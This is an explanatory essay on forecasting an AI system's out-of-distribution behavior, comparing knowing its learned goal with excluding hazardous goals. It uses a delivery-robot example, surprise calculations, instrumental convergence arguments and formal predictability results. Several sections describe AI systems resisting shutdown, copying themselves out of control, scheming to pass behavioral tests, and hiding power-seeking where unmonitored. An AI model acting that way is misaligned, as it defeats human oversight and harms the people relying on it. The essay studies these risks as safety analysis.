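# Forecasting an AI System's Behavior in New Situations: Knowing Its Goal versus Excluding Hazardous Goals

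## Knowing what a system pursues and knowing what it does not pursue

Developers train an AI system on a limited range of situations and then deploy it in a wider range. Before they deploy it, someone has to forecast how it will behave in situations its training didn't include. One way is to find out which goal the system acquired in training and work out what that goal requires in the new situations. Another is to list the goals that would be dangerous and establish that the system has none of them.

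Tests before release cover only some of the situations a system will meet, so its behavior in the rest has to be forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 independent experts helped guide, concluded that such tests cannot anticipate every way a system may later fail, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

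### A delivery robot and three doors

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a dozen office buildings and rewards it for bringing each parcel to the door with a blue sign, which marks the mail room. In all of these buildings, a painted line on the floor also ends at that door, and a lamp hangs over it. The trained robot delivers every parcel correctly. The company then sends it to a new building, where the blue sign hangs at the mail room, but the line runs to a disused loading bay and the lamp hangs over the door to an electrical room.

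The robot's *intended goal*, which its designers trained it to achieve, is delivery to the door with the blue sign. Its *learned goal* is the goal its behavior serves after training, whether or not its designers intended it. If the robot has learned to reach the lamp or the end of the line, it has a *proxy goal*, which is a learned goal that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not elsewhere. The new building is *out-of-distribution*, meaning it is unlike the situations the robot trained on.

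Suppose the robot steers around people, waits for the lift and brings its parcel undamaged to the electrical room. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Suppose instead that it turns circles in the lobby because the polished floor disrupts its sensors. This is a *capability failure*, in which a system stops acting competently out of distribution, so its behavior serves no goal. The designers specified the reward correctly in both cases, since they rewarded only deliveries to the blue sign. Bengio and colleagues use a separate term, *goal misspecification*, for cases where the goal people give a system poorly represents what they want.

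In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. In training, the agent earned rewards by visiting colored spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot around the obstacles. It kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included them, and scored worse than if it had stood still.

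Researchers draw the boundary between the two failures in slightly different places. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares two explanations of a system's route. Either the system pursues some reward function, or it runs a fixed program that optimizes nothing. The paper counts the case as goal misgeneralization if the route earns little of the intended reward and is on average more probable under the first explanation. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose a robot's camera cannot pick out blue under the new building's lighting, and the robot drives expertly to the lamp. Langosco and colleagues would class this as a goal failure, while Shah and colleagues would class it as a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues' wider definition is more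 convenient for forecasting, because the forecaster needs to know where the robot is heading, whether or not it could have found the sign.

The two kinds of failure are even harder to tell apart outside simple test environments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the wrong goal may often come with capability failure there, as when the robot heads for the lamp and falls down a staircase, which no training building had. The distinction is still worth keeping, for a reason given in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The paper considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that scores those consequences. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures, but if the scoring part is biased, they could make goal misgeneralization worse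 because the system would plan more competently toward the wrong result.

### Why good behavior in training leaves the goal open

The robot's perfect record in the training buildings fits all three goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, both make exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) optimal. They prove a lemma about training methods that may return any system that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a goal that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, such a method may return a system that pursues the divergent goal in new situations. The lemma doesn't give the probability of this outcome. Actual training methods find some of the equally successful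 solutions more often than others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to favor proxies that are easier to learn, for instance because a proxy depends on simpler features or provides reward more often.

Even if all three goals fit the record, it can still make sense to speak of *the* learned goal, because the goals lead to different behavior in other settings, including settings that never come about. Shah and colleagues require only that the behavior can be viewed as performing a task well. They don't require an inner representation of a goal or any desire, and they accept that several goals can pass this test in one setting. Friedl and colleagues include behavior in other settings in their definition of an agent, which is a map from every possible change in the environment to the policy the agent would follow under that change. The learned goal is best understood as a property of the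 whole map, and training shows only a small part of it.

More data of the same kind does not help. Langosco and colleagues write the evaluator's inference as an application of Bayes' rule. After the evaluator observes a route $\tau$, the weight of a candidate reward function $R$ is

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the weight it had before and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability of that route for a system pursuing $R$. When the sign, the line and the lamp make the observed route equally probable, the observation multiplies all three weights by the same factor, and the odds among them stay where they were. A thousand further deliveries in the training buildings would leave the evaluator no wiser about which cue the robot follows.

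Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A second version of the robot's reward could add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each step from a position $s$ to a position $s'$, where $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the blue sign and $\gamma$ is the discount that the designers apply to later rewards. Over a complete delivery, these additions sum to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so the best routes stay the same in every building. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to tell the two reward functions apart.

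Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a general condition. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ gives rise to, and $g(R)$ whatever the evaluator wants to work out from it. The data is sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

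For the robot, $f$ is its behavior in the training buildings and $g$ is its behavior in the new one. The three goals agree on $f$ but differ on $g$, so the condition fails. A forecaster needs to know which goal a system has only where the candidate goals lead to different actions. In another new building where all three cues again shared a door, for example, the goals would also agree on $g$, and the forecast would be the same whichever one the robot had learned.

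*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical systems that show how much the difference can matter. One does what its designers intend, while the other pursues an undesired goal and is clever enough to know that it would be penalized for doing so openly. The two behave identically in training, but only the second would later try to subvert human oversight.

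### Identification and exclusion

*Identification* means establishing which goal a system has learned, and *exclusion* means establishing that a system does not have a particular goal. Identification leaves the evaluator with one possible goal, while exclusion leaves a set of *surviving goals* that the system could still have.

The robot's owners might worry only about the electrical room. Their *hazard list*, the dangerous goals they identify in advance and try to rule out, then has one entry, reaching the lamp. They build a test corridor with a lamp over one door and the sign and the line at another, and the robot passes the lamp by on every run. If they accept this as proof, they can rule out the lamp, but the sign and the line remain possible goals. So does any other goal that fits the whole record, including one that nobody may have thought of, such as reaching the widest door, if the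 mail room always had the widest door and the door with the sign and the line happened to be the widest in the test corridor. Even in a simple video game, Langosco and colleagues had to run extra experiments to decide whether an agent had learned to move right or to move toward a tall wall.

Ruling out goals therefore identifies a system's actual goal only when the evaluator has a complete list of candidates and can rule out all but one. A list of hazardous goals is unlikely to make this possible, because its makers select goals based on the harm those goals would cause and have no reason to include harmless ones.

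Identifying what a system pursues is also difficult, and the system may not have a single goal. An Alignment Forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, distinguishes several kinds of motivation that would all produce the same behavior in training. A system might pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. It might behave well to gain long-term power after release. Or it might be what the post calls a kludge, a collection of separate proxies that happened to lead to rewarded behavior in training. To identify the goal of a kludge, an evaluator would have to find every proxy and the weight each one has when they conflict.

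A system's beliefs also complicate forecasting. A robot that stops at the lamp may be pursuing the lamp, or it may be pursuing the blue sign with a faulty map that places the sign over the electrical room. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states more generally that the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so nobody can recover both from behavior alone without further assumptions. An evaluator who learns that the robot pursues the sign still cannot predict where it will go without also knowing its map.

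*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes describing all the reward functions that fit a model's observed behavior, rather than trying to narrow them to one, and using that description to bound the probability of harmful actions in conditions the model has not encountered. An evaluator would need more than a list of excluded hazardous goals to do this, because the bound depends on which goals still fit the behavior.

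### What counts as a forecast

A forecast assigns a probability to each action open to the system, and the forecaster states it before seeing the behavior. For the robot in the new building, the forecast consists of four probabilities that add up to one, for the sign's door, the line's door, the lamp's door and anything else. The last probability covers capability failures, which knowledge of goals alone does not help predict, and goals that the forecaster never considered. The forecast has to come first because whichever door the robot chooses, someone can name a goal that fits afterwards. A *held-out test* guards against this by comparing a forecast with behavior that the forecaster did not use in making it. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, recommends a similar check for new AI systems, in which researchers try to predict the results of evaluations before running them.

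The forecaster must also decide how finely to distinguish between actions. A spectator can be almost certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. Similarly, someone might confidently forecast which door the robot will go to but hardly be able to forecast its path through the corridors.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formally distinguish forecasting what a system will do from forecasting what it will not do. They call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one action as inferior under every world model compatible with the system's past behavior. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. A weak prediction may be enough for safety if it rules out the dangerous action. For example, the robot's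 owners could accept not knowing where a parcel will end up if they knew it would not end up among the high-voltage cables.

However, ruling out a goal does not necessarily rule out an action. Suppose the owners have correctly ruled out the lamp as the robot's goal, but in another building the painted line leads to the electrical room. A robot that follows lines will still go there.

### The two claims

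One claim is that knowing a system's goal lets people predict its behavior in new situations. Bellot and colleagues start from the premise that if an agent behaves as if it has a certain goal or belief, people can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in situations they have not observed. The post on behavioral selection also says that identifying a system's motivations helps predict how it will act after release. Ordinary experience supports the claim, since anyone who knows what a competent person wants can often guess what that person will do next. But a known goal may not predict what an agent does when its map is faulty or its sensors are confused, and a chess player's next move can be unforeseeable even to someone who knows the player wants to win.

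Ruling out a goal can change a forecast of what a system will do. The probability removed from that goal has to go to the others, so the forecast could change considerably if few goals remain or if most of them lead to the same behavior. This counts against the claim that a list of exclusions predicts nothing. The claim is appealing because an exclusion can leave many possibilities open, as when we know only that a traveler is not going to Paris.

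Both claims can be tested if "predicts" is defined by comparing two forecasters. Both have the same information about a system and its new environment, but only one is also told the system's learned goal, or which goals have been ruled out. The extra knowledge is predictive to the extent that the informed forecaster does better on held-out tests. It predicts nothing if it gives the two forecasters no reason to assign different probabilities. Under this definition, the claims are independent. A known goal could be a poor guide to behavior without making exclusions any more useful, and exclusions could help predict what a system will avoid even where knowing its goal helps far more in predicting what it will do.

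## How much a list of excluded goals predicts

Suppose an evaluator has studied the delivery robot's training record and assigns these illustrative probabilities to its possible goals: 0.40 to reaching the sign, 0.30 to reaching the end of the line, 0.20 to reaching the lamp, and 0.10 to obstructing people, which is hazardous. Obstruction fits the record too if the mail rooms in the training buildings were all on the busiest corridor, so that every delivery put the robot in somebody's way. Suppose also that each goal leads to one action in the new building. The robot goes to the mail room if its goal is the sign, to the loading bay if it is the end of the line, and to the electrical room if it is the lamp, and it parks in the front entrance if its goal is to obstruct people. Suppose the robot then goes to the loading bay.

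### The calculation in bits

*Surprise* measures how badly a forecast did. If a forecaster assigned probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, the surprise is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. It is zero if the forecaster was certain of that outcome, and it rises by one bit each time $q$ halves.

A forecaster with only the evaluator's probabilities gave the loading bay a probability of 0.30, so the surprise is 1.74 bits. A second forecaster also knows that the robot does not have the goal of obstructing people. This forecaster removes that goal's 0.10 and divides the other probabilities by 0.90, which gives 0.44 for the sign, 0.33 for the line and 0.22 for the lamp. The surprise falls to 1.58 bits. For a forecaster who knows that the learned goal is the end of the line, the surprise is zero.

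The exclusion looks better when the evaluator was more worried at the start. If the evaluator gives the hazardous goal a probability of 0.60 and scales the others down in proportion, the line has a probability of 0.13. The uninformed forecaster's surprise is then 2.91 bits, and the exclusion removes 1.32 of them.

| Surprise when the robot goes to the loading bay | Hazard at 0.10 | Hazard at 0.60 |
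|---|---|---|
| No extra knowledge | 1.74 bits | 2.91 bits |
| Hazard excluded | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Saved by the exclusion (from unrounded figures) | 0.15 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Goal identified | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Both columns end at 1.58 bits because the exclusion leaves the same three goals in the same proportions. Greater initial worry about hazardous goals made the exclusion more informative, but the resulting forecast was no more precise.

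### The general rule

Let $p$ be the total probability of the excluded goals. Before the exclusion, the probability of an action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(a \mid g),$$

where $g$ runs over all the candidate goals. If none of the excluded goals would lead to $a$, their terms are zero. The exclusion divides the probability of every surviving goal by $1-p$, so the new probability of the action is $P'(a) = P(a)/(1-p)$, and the forecaster saves

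$$\log_2 \frac{P'(a)}{P(a)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p} \text{ bits.}$$

The probability of each remaining goal is divided by the same number, so the odds among those goals do not change. The odds of the sign over the line are four to three both before and after the exclusion.

Excluding goals saves one bit if they held half of the probability, and two bits if they held three quarters. The number of goals on a hazard list matters only through their total probability. Excluding a hundred hazardous goals with a probability of 0.001 each saves the same 0.15 bits as excluding the single goal with a probability of 0.10.

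The rule assumes that the excluded goals would not have produced the outcome. If they would have produced it with probability $q$, the new forecast is

$$P'(a) = \frac{P(a) - pq}{1-p},$$

which is higher than the old one only if $q$ is smaller than $P(a)$. Imagine a building where the painted line ends at the front entrance. The uninformed forecaster gives the entrance 0.40, from the line and the hazardous goal together, and has a surprise of 1.32 bits when the robot goes there. The informed forecaster gives it 0.33 and has a surprise of 1.58 bits, so this forecaster did worse after hearing something true. That can happen in a single case, though with sound probabilities it cannot happen on average.

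If $q$ equals $P(a)$ for every action, excluding the goals does not change the forecast. For example, ruling out the undesired goal in Shah, Krakovna and colleagues' pair of hypothetical systems would not change any forecast about behavior in training.

Before running the test for the hazard, an evaluator can expect it to save more than 0.15 bits. If the hazard has a probability of 0.10, nine tests in ten will exclude it and save 0.15 bits each. The tenth will find it, which identifies the goal and saves 3.32 bits. The average saving is 0.47 bits, most of which comes from the tests that the robot fails.

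### When exclusions do predict

Excluding goals predicts behavior as well as identifying the goal does if only one goal remains. Ruling out the sign, the lamp and obstruction would make the loading bay certain and save all 1.74 bits. The result would be weaker if the candidate list were incomplete. If the evaluator had moved 0.05 of probability from the lamp to goals nobody has thought of, the same three exclusions would leave the line with a probability of 0.30 out of 0.35, or 0.86.

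Exclusions also help a good deal with prediction if they remove most of the probability, as they did when the hazard had a probability of 0.60. At 0.99, they would save 6.64 bits. So the stronger people's grounds for suspecting a hazard, the more they learn from excluding it.

Some questions are only about what a system won't do. The owners may only want to know whether the robot will stay out of the front entrance. With the hazard at 0.60, the uninformed forecaster assigns 0.40 to the robot staying out, which gives 1.32 bits of surprise when it does. Excluding the hazardous goal removes all of that surprise, so for this question it is as useful as knowing the robot's actual goal. The resulting forecast is a weak prediction in Bellot and colleagues' sense.

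A list of excluded goals can therefore sometimes predict something about a system's behavior. But the prediction in the last case depended on the assumption that only a robot with the goal of obstructing people would obstruct them.

### Harmless goals and harmful means

A robot on its way to the blue sign might obstruct people without having obstruction as its goal, for example by standing in the lift doors so that nobody else can call the lift away. Suppose each of the three surviving goals leads to obstruction like this with probability 0.25. The exclusion then lowers the probability of obstruction from $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.25 = 0.325$ to 0.25. Owners who took the exclusion to mean that the robot would keep out of people's way would be wrong one time in four.

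Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that this problem is general. He disputed the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He explains the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper. He takes an intelligent system to be one that chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. A chess robot can't play once it is switched off, so it rates any action that lets people switch it off very low, and it acts to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it tries to get them. It would stop working toward chess if someone changed its goal, so it also protects the goal. Developers could put up barriers, but Omohundro thought a capable system would treat these as further problems to solve.

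The argument would also hold for almost any other goal in place of chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. He argues that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation and keeping one's current final goals intact.

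Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would aim for. If its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, a forecaster can predict from that goal. If it copies a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about its final goals can still predict that it will pursue subgoals useful for nearly any final goal. Bostrom expected this last method to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognize what would help them.

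If he is right, a list of excluded goals does little to predict the hazardous behavior that matters most. Suppose an AI system would resist shutdown with probability 0.90 under every goal that remains after the exclusion. Ruling out a goal that had probability 0.10 and would certainly lead to resistance lowers the forecast probability of resistance only from 0.91 to 0.90.

Bostrom and Omohundro both attached conditions to their arguments. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. He also noted that software able to copy itself might have little reason to protect any one copy, and that an agent might change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise credible. Omohundro defined his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." The system must also have the relevant options, and a chess program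 that can output only legal moves has no way to resist being shut down.

### From a useful means to a forecast

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, turned the informal argument into theorems. They measure the power of a state $s$ by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

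Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because power should reflect what the agent can still reach, not what it already has. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as $\gamma$ approaches one.

One theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions. If the futures available in the first region include a relabeled copy of those in the second, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if you take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the first action as favor the second.

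Once an agent is shut down, it has only one possible future. If a patient agent could settle permanently in any of five states, including shutdown, and five different rewards were assigned to those states in every possible order, shutdown would get the highest reward in one-fifth of the arrangements. In the other four-fifths, the agent would do better by staying on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it forecasts much. He separates three claims that often go under one name:

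- Certain means would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue those means.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues prove results about which options are useful, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

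Thorstad also objects to predicting what agents do from the number of states in a region, as the original argument about shutdown did. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going in. Developers would then have an easy substitute for an off switch if agents really did go in. The alternative is that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

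Thorstad's most important objection for forecasting is that an agent maximizes its own reward function and not the shuffled versions. Training does not assign goals nearly as randomly as the shuffle does, so the count does not carry over to real systems. The evaluator gave the robot's sign 0.40 because training favored it, and listing another thousand possible goals would have barely changed that number. To support the view that training can favor decent goals, Thorstad points out that language models understand moral reasons well, and reports that GPT-4o refused in conversation to infect people with tumors to speed up cancer research. A chat answer like this is weak evidence of what a system would do as an agent with real options, so his objection leaves open how probable power-seeking is.

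Other work finds limits on what convergence predicts, even where it exists. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose results Thorstad reports, finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but he argues that disempowering humans might close some options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Gallow's general finding as one of biases toward certain choices, not guarantees. The paper defends a version of convergence that does not depend on a distribution of goals, but concedes to him that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." If a bias raises the probability of some behavior from 0.50 to 0.55, a forecaster who accounts for it is only 0.14 bits less surprised when the behavior occurs.

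*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important element of truth in instrumental convergence but notes that in many situations no option gives more power than another. The delivery robot gains no power by choosing the loading bay over the mail room, so instrumental convergence doesn't help forecast which it will choose. It could help forecast whether the robot will let a technician switch it off on the way.

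Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to keep the probability that an AI system will use harmful means well above zero, even for goals that have not been excluded, but it does not determine what that probability is.

### Excluding a behavior

An evaluator who has excluded some goals, by showing that $P(g) = 0$ for each, can exclude a behavior $X$ only by showing that $P(X \mid g) = 0$ for every remaining goal in the situations the system will actually meet. The system's owners could then forecast, without knowing which goal it has, that $X$ won't happen. If the evaluator hasn't shown this for some of the remaining goals, and those goals have total probability $r$, the probability of $X$ can still be as high as $r$. Those goals include the ones nobody has thought of, so $r$ is seldom zero.

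One way to exclude a behavior is to take away the option. A robot that cannot enter the lift when people are waiting won't hold the doors against them. A forecaster can predict this without knowing the robot's goal, as long as they are confident that the restriction holds.

Another way is to test for the behavior and train against it. Ngo and colleagues argue that because power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn reward, penalizing the instances people observe could end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or that happens where nobody is monitoring closely. After such training, a clean record would show only that the system avoids $X$ under observation, and the goals not ruled out would include some that lead to $X$ when it is not observed.

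A list of forbidden behaviors also has gaps, a problem alignment researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbor*. A system that pursues a long-term goal and has learned not to lie may find a way to gain power without lying. Adding entries to the list rules out more ways to gain power, but the evaluator has to know that the list covers all of them, which would be hard to establish for a very capable system with many options.

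### Forecasting only that a system will not go rogue

The best case for relying on exclusion comes from Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on how to build powerful AI systems safely. He argues that safety requires only that a system not go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown, copying itself out of its developers' control or trying to take over, even if it generalizes poorly in other respects. The system only has to meet this standard on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, meaning situations where going rogue is a real option. An evaluator needs to know almost nothing about what else the system will do.

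*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) applies this to systems with strange motives. Suppose one system values honesty, and another values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If the first system is safe because its honesty keeps it from deceiving people to gain power, the second may be safe too, depending on whether the two concepts also agree in the dangerous cases that actually arise. This is Skalse and colleagues' condition applied to those cases.

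Carlsmith thinks precision matters much more for a system that optimizes the whole future according to its values, since a small error in those values could have enormous effects. Refusing a rogue option is closer to classifying an image. Many image classifiers are reliable enough to use on pictures unlike their training data, even though they make some mistakes that no human would make.

Carlsmith's account of when a system goes rogue uses four quantities: how much it wants the power it would gain, how averse it is to the available routes, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option. An evaluator could know all four without being able to name the system's goal, so Carlsmith does show that forecasting its behavior doesn't require identifying that goal. But a list of goals the system lacks would not reveal the aversions it has, such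 as a strong aversion to deceiving people.

Carlsmith is sure that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. This is one of two examples he offers where confidence comes easily. He is confident because he has long been acquainted with Bob's character and knows why Bob behaves well, so the example doesn't show that an evaluator could do without this kind of knowledge too and forecast safety from good behavior alone.

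The other example relies less on a theory of the system's motives. Developers train a system to finish its tasks without pressing a button that would give it more computing power. They want to know whether it will also leave the button alone when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check whether the system leaves the button alone with each group. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, even without such a theory.

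The inference works because Dolphins fans differ from Jets fans in no way that should affect the button, and because the system is not behaving well just to pass the tests. Carlsmith doubts that either condition will always hold for dangerous inputs. Dangerous inputs give the system options it never had before, so the move to them from safe inputs may be unlike any change that developers can study safely. And a *scheming* system, one that behaves well in order to gain power later, tries to act exactly like a safe one. He expects that a scheming system that is good enough at this will be hard to identify with behavioral tests alone.

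How much ruling out scheming reduces risk depends on how other systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of scheming is 0.05, that a scheming system would take a real rogue option with probability 0.90, and that a system that behaves well for any other reason would take it with probability 0.01. The overall risk is $0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or about 0.055. Ruling out scheming lowers it to 0.01, a reduction of more than four fifths. But if the probability for other systems is 0.20, the risk falls only from 0.235 to 0.20. Ruling out scheming does not help the evaluator determine whether 0.01 or 0.20 is correct.

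Carlsmith does give a reason to favor a low figure. If a system follows instructions on every safe input and isn't trying to mislead anyone, he writes, the worry that it will seize power in particular would look "weirdly specific" without the arguments for instrumental convergence. The limits that Thorstad and Gallow place on those arguments would therefore lower the figure, but not to any definite value. Carlsmith remains quite concerned about failures at this stage even after scheming has been ruled out.

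To choose a value, the evaluator has to know something about what produces the good behavior and whether it will still operate when the system has new options. This can be much less than the system's whole goal, such as an aversion that the evaluator has measured across many held-out changes of situation, including changes in what the system can do. Carlsmith adds that if the motives behind the behavior are alien, people will find it harder to predict how those motives apply in a new case. Honesty and schmonesty might both be safe, but an evaluator who knows only that the system has one or the other cannot tell in advance in which dangerous cases they would lead to different behavior.

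## How far a known goal fixes behavior in a new environment: formal results

An evaluator who knows a system's goal must still work out which action the system will expect to serve that goal in the new environment, and may have only its training behavior as evidence. Bellot and colleagues study this step separately. They assume that an observer can see how well an agent achieves its own goal, and ask what the agent's past behavior implies about its choices once the environment changes.

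A *structural causal model* represents the agent's beliefs. It is a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors. The model gives the probability of an event when nobody intervenes, and its probability when someone forces a variable to take a particular value. Forcing $Z$ to be 1 is written $do(Z=1)$. The agent doesn't need to contain such equations, as long as some model of this kind accounts for its behavior.

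An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its actions there are correct. For every action $d$,

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V),$$

where $V$ is everything the observer measures, $\hat{P}_d$ is the probability in the agent's model and $P_d$ is the real one. Bellot and colleagues think this may be reasonable for a system that developers trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. The observer also needs to know the results of actions the agent normally avoids, so the agent must have tried all of them at some point, for example while exploring.

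### Two models that fit the same record

In the paper's main example, a medical AI gives each patient treatment 0 or treatment 1 and tries to make recovery as likely as possible. The AI is grounded in its training environment. A patient's blood pressure, $Z$, is either 0 or 1. The patients belong to five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1 for everyone.

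The table shows who recovers in training, and who would recover with the second drug according to two models the AI might have learned. Each cell gives the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1.

| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Recovers in training | With $Z$ fixed at 1, model A | With $Z$ fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
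| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The AI's choice is easy to predict in its training environment. Treatment 1 works for more patients there, so a competent AI that wants recoveries chooses it. Both models reproduce the training record exactly, but they lead to opposite choices once the second drug fixes $Z$. An AI with model A expects treatment 1 to help 80% of patients and treatment 0 to help 20%, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects treatment 1 to help 40% and treatment 0 to help 80%, so it chooses treatment 0.

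The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. The training data included none of these patients with $Z=1$. A forecaster who considered the two models equally likely would give each treatment a probability of 0.5 and get one bit of surprise from whichever the AI chose, and a forecaster who didn't know the AI's goal could do just as well.

### What the record does settle

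For patients who already had $Z=1$, the second drug changes nothing, so their results carry over from training. The other patients might all recover, or none of them might. Under treatment 1, types 1 and 4 are certain to recover and the other three types are unknown, so the share who recover is between 0.4 and 1. Under treatment 0, only type 4 is certain to recover and type 1 is certain not to, so the share is between 0.2 and 0.8.

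Treatment 1 therefore does worst in comparison if it helps 0.4 of the patients while treatment 0 helps 0.8. Written out for any set of probabilities, its smallest possible advantage in the AI's eyes is

$$\min \Delta_{1 \succ 0} = P_1(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) + P_0(Z{=}1, Y{=}0) - 1,$$

where $Y=1$ means recovery and the subscripts show the treatment. In the example this is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is $0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$.

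The observer can rule out an action if some other action's smallest possible advantage over it is positive. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Both of the smallest advantages here are negative, so the medical AI isn't even weakly predictable. The record still provides some information, since without it both values would be $-1$.

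A constructed case shows what it takes for the prediction to succeed. Suppose that 0.9 of the patients in training had $Z=1$. Suppose also that 0.8 of all patients had $Z=1$ and recovered under treatment 1, and that 0.6 had $Z=1$ and failed to recover under treatment 0. Then

$$\min \Delta_{1 \succ 0} = 0.8 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.4.$$

Treatment 1 helps at least 80% of patients, and treatment 0 helps at most 40%. The AI will therefore not choose treatment 0, whatever it believes about the remaining 10%. Because there are only two treatments, the AI is also strongly predictable. By the rule for exclusions, a forecaster who had given each treatment a probability of 0.5 would save one bit.

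Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this calculation to any number of actions, and to changes that fix several variables at known values. It requires that one action do better than another even when everything unknown is counted against the first and in favor of the second. This condition is exact, because whenever it fails for an action, two models fit the record, one in which the action is best and one in which it isn't.

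The condition is hard to meet. Neither of the two probabilities in the formula can exceed the share of patients who had $Z=1$ in training. Unless the treatments affect blood pressure, more than half of the patients must have had $Z=1$ in training for the observer to rule anything out. The theorem can help when a change makes a common condition universal, but not when the condition was rare in training.

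In these worst-case results, a strange model counts as much as a plausible one if both fit the record. Under Model B, a medical AI would believe that raising $Z$ from 0 to 1 makes treatment 0 work for every patient the change affects and treatment 1 work for none of them. A forecaster with reason to doubt that training produces such beliefs can give treatment 1 a high probability, but that confidence comes from the reason for doubt, not from the goal or the record.

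### What the agent believes about causes

The delivery robot's new building is a harder case than the medical one. The sign, the line and the lamp were never at separate doors in training, so the new arrangement had zero probability there and the formula gives $-1$ for every pair of doors. Taken literally, this means even a robot known to want the sign could go anywhere.

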